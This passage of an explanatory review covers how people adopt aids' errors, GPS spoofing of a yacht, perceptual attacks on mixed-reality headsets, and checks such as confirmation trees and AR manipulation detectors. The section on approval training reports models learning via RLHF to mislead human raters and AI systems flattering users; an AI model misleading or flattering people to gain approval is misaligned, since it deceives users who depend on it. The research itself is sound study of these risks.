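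Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, took the aid away. Their participants sorted squares of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, by which colour was more common, and after a short practice they could do this almost perfectly. A fictitious AI labelled each sample positive or negative. It was right on 50 of 60 samples, and all ten errors were on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always mislabelled. In the first experiment, people with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for people without it.

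Later experiments added a second phase with the AI off. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated the test with new participants and moved the AI's errors to samples with 60% dark cells. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | With the AI | Straight after, without it | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
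| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warned that AI can err | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

The comparison group in the third 2023 experiment worked alone first and then got the AI. Its error rate on these samples rose from 7% to 37%, so 40 trials of doing the task well unaided gave no protection. Noticing mistakes in the AI's advice didn't protect participants much either, since 58% of them in the second experiment and 81% in the third said they had spotted some.

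Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors persisted either because people were slow to go back to looking carefully or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. Careless people would have made mistakes in both directions, but in the 2023 study, after the AI was turned off, participants misjudged only 1 or 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells. These were as close to the boundary as the samples they kept getting wrong, but on the other side. Participants also tended to put samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, in the category that the AI's errors favoured. Some people seem to have moved their criterion towards the one that the AI's labels implied.

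Warnings didn't help consistently. In the first of the 2026 experiments, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the critical samples while using it. Those who read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and those who read neither misjudged 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the AI phase. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased cut the misjudgment rate from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Afterwards, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, but it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either. The students who got no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so they didn't think it infallible, but people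 can't work out which samples to distrust from an overall error rate.

The carry-over is well replicated, but only by one laboratory, using a fictitious AI and a task that people hardly needed help with. The second phase also followed directly on the first, so nobody knows whether the effect would last overnight. There is independent evidence that a biased aid influences people while they are using it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, biased recommendations strengthened or reversed people's gender-stereotyped choices, depending on the direction of the bias. The result held when the researchers doubled the size of each group to 96.

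### Compromised aids: a yacht and three headset tricks

An attacker can deliberately bias an aid so that its user adopts the error. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* showed people an AI's readings of others' emotions, biased towards the positive or the negative, and viewers' impressions of those others shifted the same way without their realising it. The attacker can also choose when the error appears and how fast it grows.

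In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin, aboard by invitation, gradually falsified the satellite position of a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, about 30 miles off the coast of Italy. According to UT Austin's *spoofing a superyacht at sea* (2013), the navigation system showed the yacht drifting off its line, and the crew steered to correct it. The yacht was actually on course, so each correction took it slightly off. After several corrections it was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one, while the electronic chart still showed it following the line. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded.

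"The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said. But a crew that has just ordered a correction expects to feel a turn, and can't feel whether it is taking the ship back to its intended track or away from it. The crew's unaided estimate of their position was also far too noisy to reveal an error of a few hundred metres. They were right to give the satellite position nearly all the weight, which is why the falsification worked. Wind and current carried the Royal Majesty off course, whereas the yacht's crew steered off course themselves by responding sensibly to their instruments. One demonstration doesn't show how often crews would be fooled, although Humphreys said he had not known beforehand how hard such an attack was to detect.

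People wearing mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to a view of the real room, ought to be harder to mislead because they can still see the room. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, tested this with 21 people, mostly young adults in technology, who believed they were helping to evaluate the headset.

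In the first task, people had to click as soon as a red box on a real monitor turned green. The headset sometimes laid a virtual box over the real one. When the virtual box was green and the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 people clicked, though they could have seen the red box because the virtual one was slightly out of line and partly transparent. When both boxes were red, six people clicked anyway, perhaps out of surprise. Without any virtual boxes, nobody had clicked early in 168 tries. The false boxes also slowed people on the normal tries in between. By the researchers' standard, 39% of those clicks were late, compared with 6% before the manipulation began.

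In the second manipulation, the headset played a series of sounds while people memorised a sequence of flashing buttons. Twelve people failed at the fourth level, compared with two without the sounds, and seven of the 20 whose interviews survived had at first thought the sounds were real. In the third, participants counted virtual playing cards while a message on the monitor behind the cards asked them to raise a hand. Thirteen of 21 responded only after the cards had gone, including ten who had been told to watch their surroundings.

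Most participants didn't suspect an attacker. Fourteen of the 20 first assumed the virtual boxes or sounds were glitches, and some thought they were there to help. Two people tried to swat the false green box away. Others worked out a strategy, which could backfire. One participant noticed that a virtual green box had appeared together with the real one, decided to click whenever a virtual box came up, and then clicked on a red box. Cheng and colleagues say the sample is too small and too uniform to generalise from. They also had no group with harmless overlays, so some of the slowing may come from having anything pop up in front of the task.

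People who know that an attack may come still have trouble recognising it. In *Just stop doing everything for now!* (Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues, 2025), ten pairs of students received a briefing on security attacks, then worked together from separate rooms to build a picture of a rocket from shared virtual shapes. In one round, moving certain shapes moved different ones instead, and about 30% of participants reported no attack. This trick has a counterpart on ordinary websites. In another round, shapes in one region of the room didn't respond from a distance, though nothing looked wrong, and over half of participants reported no attack. This second kind of attack has few counterparts on a flat screen.

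About 30% of participants also reported an attack in the round that had none. Treating these reports as false alarms gives a pooled sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 for the familiar kind of attack and below 0.5 for the immersive kind. Participants who reported an attack often named the wrong one. Participants blamed the network, their own pinching gestures or their partner. One saw a finished part of the rocket come apart and told their partner to stop moving things.

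The familiar attack was also more disruptive than the immersive one, so the study doesn't show that people miss immersive attacks because they are unfamiliar. The familiar attack lengthened the task from 5.3 to 8.5 minutes, while the increase to 6.5 minutes under the immersive attack wasn't significant. People rated their own performance highest under the immersive attack. Many got around it by walking up to the shapes, but only one mentioned doing so, so they had adapted to the problem without noting it as a problem. Both attacks interfered more with what people could move than with what they saw, so the study is weaker evidence about misperception than Cheng's.

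### Misaligned aids and the reward for being believed

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If p is the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

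If an aid is right 70% of the time, and users accept 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 75%. Approval would rise to 81% if the aid's accuracy increased to 82%, or if its accuracy stayed the same but its wrong answers became convincing enough that users accepted 60% of them. Training on approval therefore rewards both changes equally.

In this formula, each extra point of accuracy raises approval by a − b points, so the reward for accuracy depends on how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones. A blind person who asks for the dose on a medicine bottle and rates the answer at once may have no way to tell whether it is right. In that case a equals b, and greater accuracy does not raise approval. Approval is therefore least useful as a training signal for the people who depend most on the aid, unless they rate answers after finding out whether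 they were right, like the diarist whose friend could see the mould on the cheese.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that their models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained language models in the usual way, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and asked people to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

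People also seem to like being agreed with. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on AI and mental health, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by M. Cheng and colleagues (a different Cheng from the headset experiments). They found that flattering, over-agreeable answers are common across leading AI systems and make users trust, prefer and depend on them more. The answers concerned personal conflicts, where users seldom have a measurement to check them against.

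The evidence for perceptual aids is thin. Wen and colleagues tested text and code, so applying their results to headsets and image describers is an inference. The evidence for visual assistants is circumstantial: the app that changed the price it gave for a dog bed at its blind user's suggestion, the diary researchers' untested suspicion about approval training, and the strong influence of text on models that answer questions about images.

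Blind participants who compared several AI descriptions caught the most errors with the merged text that kept the models' disagreements, yet they rated it the least reliable. Training an image describer on ratings like these might therefore push it towards a single confident description. To test this fairly, researchers could train the same describer twice, once on immediate ratings and once on ratings that users gave after learning the truth, and compare how many errors users of each version accepted.

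### Does it matter whether the overlay looks real?

Louis Rosenberg, who worked on augmented reality in the early 1990s, thinks the greatest danger comes from virtual objects that people take for part of the world. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) distinguishes devices that annotate a person's view, such as most smart glasses, from those that change the person's model of what is around them. The second kind depends on distal attribution, the process of experiencing a sensation as belonging to something out in the world. For example, people whose walking stick sinks into mud feel soft ground ahead, although only the stick presses on their hand.

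Rosenberg argues that people treat a virtual object as real if it is consistent, even if it isn't very detailed. It has to stay in place, respond to touch, interact properly with real objects, and keep sight, sound and touch in sync. In the early research, delays as short as 70 milliseconds could spoil the effect. Recent headsets meet these conditions much better, and AI that can see the wearer's surroundings should remove more of the inconsistencies. Companies could then place products, or people wearing adverts, in a street where only one passer-by would see them. Such an overlay could come from a misaligned aid, if the headset's maker sells the space, or from a compromised one, if an outsider inserts it. Rosenberg proposes a law requiring promotional objects to look different from real ones, for example by glowing or shimmering.

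Rosenberg's point about noticing fits what happens when people fuse two cues. Someone who mistakes a virtual car for a real one sees a single car and has no discrepancy to think about. *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) reports a pilot in which three people steered a toy car through a model city while a headset altered the names on the buildings. Two of them didn't notice and drove to the hospital instead of the hotel they had been asked to reach. The sample is too small to prove much, but the altered signs were part of the scene, as Rosenberg's argument requires.

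People can recognise that something is virtual and still be influenced by it. In *Is It Real?* (2026), 23 of 26 people walked around at least one virtual obstacle, and 20 of those 23 knew that the obstacles were virtual. Some said that going around was easy. One pointed out that a virtual object might be hiding a real one, which is a good reason, because an overlay blocks the view behind it even when people know it is virtual. Participants also kept using virtual labels to choose between products after recognising that the labels were virtual. Cheng's misaligned, see-through green box could hardly pass for part of the monitor, but it still got 15 of 21 people to click.

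Plain annotations have misled people at least as badly. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the labels sat above the samples in coloured type. People followed them, noticed that they were sometimes wrong, and kept making the same errors after the labels were removed. The yacht's crew were looking at an ordinary chart. None of these studies presented the same false information both as an object in the scene and as a note on top of it, so they can't show which does more harm. They do show that recognising an overlay as artificial does little to stop people acting on it.

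A rule that promotional objects must glow would have helped the three people in *Is It Real?* who were actually deceived, and perhaps few of the other 20. It would bind advertisers and headset makers, but an intruder who had taken over a headset would leave out the glow. A wearer who had learned to rely on the glow would then have less reason to doubt objects without it.

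## Keeping an independent check on the aid

A wearer can check a headset only against something that would probably look different if the headset were wrong. Philosophers have used the example of a driver and a fuel gauge to study why some checks fail this test.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who relies on her fuel gauge without having found out whether it works. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the story over ten days. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she again concludes that it was right. After ten days she believes the gauge has a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

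Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about where she goes wrong. Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to work, a reliabilist seems bound to accept each of her daily beliefs and then her conclusion. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable. Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake comes on the first day, when she trusts an unchecked gauge about the tank.

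Others defend parts of her reasoning. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* discusses a reliabilist reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, because it approves bad gauges as readily as good ones. Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to block the problem. James Van Cleve warns that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, since nobody can check their senses without using them.

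Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* gives the most useful diagnosis of what goes wrong when people check an aid against itself. Roxanne tests her fuel gauge using only its own readings, so she knows before she starts that nothing she sees will count against it. Her result therefore can't count in its favour either. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. A dipstick is a better check because it can contradict the gauge.

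The value of a check therefore depends on how much more often it agrees with a working aid than with a faulty one. Roxanne's check always agrees with her gauge, whether or not the gauge works, so the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. If a dipstick agreed with a working gauge 95% of the time and with a broken one 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.5, and one agreement would raise a 50% probability that the gauge works to about 90%. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same problem as Roxanne, because the positions they plotted every hour to check the GPS unit came from the unit itself.

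### Agreement after the senses have shifted

A wearer's eyes start out as a dipstick for the headset and can gradually turn into a second fuel gauge. In the drift model earlier, the headset ends up reading 40 cm too far after 200 uses, and the wearer's eyes, which have adapted to it, 36 cm too far. Suppose the wearer counts any gap under 15 cm as agreement:

| State of the wearer's eyes | Agreement with an accurate headset | Agreement with a headset that reads 40 cm too far | Ratio |
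|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82% | 1.3% | 65 |
| Adapted halfway (20 cm too far) | 82% | 33% | 2.5 |
| Adapted as in the model (36 cm too far) | 82% | 79% | 1.03 |

The first column assumes unadapted eyes in every row, because an accurate headset gives them nothing to adapt to. In the last row, agreement provides almost no evidence. The middle row is probably more realistic, since people who walked curved paths in virtual reality for two weeks carried over somewhat more than half of the curve. Even then, agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems to the wearer. A tape measure remains just as useful as a check because it doesn't adapt.

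### Separate judgments and a second person

People who answer before they see a machine's advice still have to settle any disagreement themselves. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", which gives that job to someone else. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's help, breaks the tie.

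Tests of the tree used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases.

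The researchers simulated the tree by taking judgments that people had made without AI, pairing those people in every possible way, and calculating what each pair would have decided. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was in dispute, which might change how they judge it.

The gain came from how the two arrangements settled disagreements:

| Who settled the disagreement | Right answer when the AI was right | Right answer when the AI was wrong |
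|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second people did worse when the AI was wrong, presumably because those cases were hard for people too. But disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%, so the tree gained more than it lost.

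Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. If the two people are each right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the tree is right with probability

p × a + p² × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a × p.

In the fog, two wearers who are each right on 77% of looks, with a headset that is right on 93%, would together be right on 92.5% and need the second wearer on 26% of looks. A single wearer who hears the beep before looking and shifts their criterion too little is right on only 88%. Copying the headset would be better than either, at 93.3%. When the two 77% wearers agree, they are right 92% of the time, so they shouldn't overrule a machine that is right more often.

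The tree did worst where people had little skill at the task. They could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% correct), while the AI was right on 87%. In three comparisons on these reviews, people who saw the AI's advice with explanations or examples beat the tree. The tree's accuracy also depended on the tie-breaker. It was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third of people, and 6 to 17 points more accurate when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third. An organisation could therefore save its best judges for the disputed cases.

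The tree mainly corrects underuse. It also keeps the AI's errors from swaying people's judgments, and people who keep working unaided have less chance to adapt to the aid. It doesn't catch errors that the person and the AI share, because nobody looks again when they agree. An attacker could exploit this by altering only the cases that people also get wrong. The tree also needs time and a second judge, which a driver in fog doesn't have, and a blind person asking about a label can't make the first judgment.

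### Confidence that separates right from wrong

Someone working alone needs to know which of the aid's answers to doubt, and can judge this from the aid's confidence if the aid has high metacognitive sensitivity.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether an AI's sensitivity can matter more than its accuracy. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. The 110 participants watched moving dots for three seconds and chose which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials.

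| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than each of three AIs that were right 66% of the time, and all three differences were statistically significant. It was no more accurate than its users, but it indicated when they should rely on their own judgment.

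People still didn't get everything they could from the best AI. Someone who took its answer whenever it was right, and otherwise kept their own, would have reached about 84%. The same strategy with the 55% AI would have given about 81%, so people came closer to the limit with the less accurate AI.

Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so they had an unusually good chance to find out what the confidence meant. In the study with seven artificial advisers described earlier, participants also got feedback but still made too little use of informative confidence.

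Developers can correct an AI that is generally overconfident by rescaling its confidence scores after training. Li and Steyvers note that getting the scores to better separate right answers from wrong ones usually requires changing the model or its training. Better separation doesn't always conflict with accuracy, since the more accurate language models in the benchmark data they examined also tended to separate their right and wrong answers better.

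Showing an AI's confidence reduces both underuse and over-reliance when that confidence is clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It has no value for a person who is only guessing and has nobody else to ask, because that person should follow the AI every time, but a blind user who can phone a friend could use it to decide when to call. It doesn't reveal slow drift, since a headset whose zero point has moved may show the same confidence as before. It also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can falsify the confidence along with the answer.

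### Showing the parts of the evidence

An AI that draws on several kinds of evidence usually gives one combined answer. It could also show a separate answer for each kind, so that the user can see any conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge, from photographs and technical details, whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. One group saw only the combined verdict of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while the other also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the details. Half of each group also got explanations.

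The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore told participants nothing about whether the AI was right, but they treated it as proof:

| Separate verdicts | What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
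| Agreed | Separate verdicts too | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Separate verdicts too | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Showing the parts made people more willing to follow the AI when the parts agreed, and made almost no difference when they disagreed. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, a statistically significant gain, mainly because people accepted more correct advice. They did not get better at catching errors. The group that saw both the parts and the explanations got only 66.9% right, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

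Both verdicts came from the same model, which may repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is closer to Roxanne's perfect record than to an independent check like a dipstick. In ordinary use, though, agreement often makes an answer more likely to be right, so the participants' habit of trusting it may serve them better outside the experiment. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement was uninformative here.

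Blind participants who heard where several AI descriptions differed did catch more errors, as reported earlier. Only they used the disagreements, perhaps because their task was to look for doubtful claims, while the car buyers had to reach a verdict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, along with how reliable the AI is in such cases, but they did not test this version in their experiment.

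As tested, this measure reduces underuse of the aid but makes over-reliance worse. It could expose an attack on one kind of evidence, such as a doctored photograph, but only if people act on the conflict. An attacker who controls the whole model can make the parts agree.

### Cases with known answers

Roxanne could also fill the tank to the brim and see whether the gauge reads "full". Testing an aid on a case with a known answer checks it against something that doesn't depend on the aid or on senses that may have adapted to it.

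Suppose the wearer measures out 300 cm with a tape and looks at a car parked there. If the headset reads 10 cm too far, the average of four readings will be off by four standard errors, because the only noise is the headset's 5 cm. Comparing the headset with the wearer's own eyes is noisier, so it would take about 20 comparisons to be as certain. After the long drift in the model, a single reading would be off by 40 cm, or eight times the headset's noise. With the headset off, the wearer could also use the same car to find the 36 cm error in their own eyesight.

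Cases with known answers could also teach people when to trust an aid, by giving them some of the feedback they seldom get in ordinary use. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so mixing known targets into a screener's work might keep the screener searching. None of the experiments described so far tested inserted cases as a safeguard, so these benefits are inferences.

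Test cases must resemble the hard cases in real use. A blind person could test an app on a can they have already identified by its barcode, but success with a large, flat label is weak evidence that the app can read small print on a curved bottle. Rare failures are also easy to miss. An aid that fails at random on one case in 50 would pass 35 tests in a row about half the time, and 150 in a row about 5% of the time.

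A written record of disagreements between the aid and the person can expose a constant error, and it takes less work than setting up tests because it uses cases that come up anyway. But it can't show whether the aid or the person is wrong, and it becomes less useful as the person's senses adapt. An occasional case with a known answer makes up for both weaknesses.

The record and the test cases together are the best of these defences against slow drift. They can also reveal underuse by showing people how often they wrongly overruled the aid. They are weak against deliberate deception, because an attacker can leave recognisable test cases alone or save the false reading for the one occasion that matters.

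### Overlays that users can see and remove

When an aid changes the picture itself, the obvious way to check it is to look at the unchanged picture. With a visible mark on every overlay, users can see that there is something to check, and a button that removes overlays lets them see the original.

People can usually spot a misleading overlay when they can see the scene with and without it. For *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025), 26 people watched pairs of videos, one showing a real scene and the other the same scene with virtual content added. In some pairs the addition changed the meaning, for example by turning the 3 on an exit sign into an 8, or "traces of nuts" on a food label into "traces of milk". Participants rated how strongly they agreed that an attack had occurred, and their agreement with the researchers' labels averaged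 4.53 out of 5. They knew what to look for, though, and a user who suspects nothing has little reason to press the button.

Software could make the comparison for them. Xiu and Gorlatova built a system that reads the text in both views, passes the text and the images to an AI model, and prompts it in four steps to judge whether the virtual content could mislead someone. On their own dataset of 452 video pairs, the system was right 88.94% of the time with GPT-4o, catching 215 of 241 attacks and raising false alarms on 24 of 211 harmless pairs. Accuracy fell to 75% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

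The result also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to assume that users are easily confused, it caught 228 attacks but raised 125 false alarms. This instruction shifted the criterion and also lowered sensitivity (d′) from about 2.4 to 1.4.

More than half of the pairs contained an attack, but attacks would be very rare in ordinary use. If one overlay in 1,000 were an attack, the original error rates would produce about 130 alarms for every real one. The true figure might be lower, since the researchers designed many of the harmless overlays to look like attacks. Still, people who get mostly false alarms may stop checking.

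The system took 7.07 seconds on average to reach a decision in simulation and 7.17 seconds in 30 trials on a phone. A car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time, so a driver could have taken the wrong exit before the warning came. Xiu and Gorlatova say the delay may rule out assisted driving and working alongside robots, but is acceptable for tasks such as indoor navigation or assembly training. Faster versions were much less accurate. For example, GPT-4o took 3.35 seconds when asked for a verdict without the intermediate steps, and was right 63% of the time. Newer models may narrow this trade-off.

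A companion system looks for overlays that block important objects, such as a virtual arrow in front of a stop sign, and makes those overlays transparent. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) reports up to 92.15% accuracy on 306 image pairs, with an average delay of 533 milliseconds. A car at the same speed travels about 7 metres in that time, which makes this system far more practical, but it doesn't catch changes to a sign's meaning when the sign isn't blocked.

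Marks, removal and detection software all address deception by misleading content, and may help with accidental errors in labels and outlines. They do not address underuse. They would also miss slow drift like that in redirected walking, where the headset turns the whole scene and adds no object that anyone could mark or remove.

These checks also depend on an unaltered view of the real scene. If the headset shows the world through its cameras, it supplies both the view without overlays and the detection software's raw images. Someone who controls the whole device could falsify both, and the comparison would find nothing wrong. To check the scene independently, the wearer would have to take the headset off and look.
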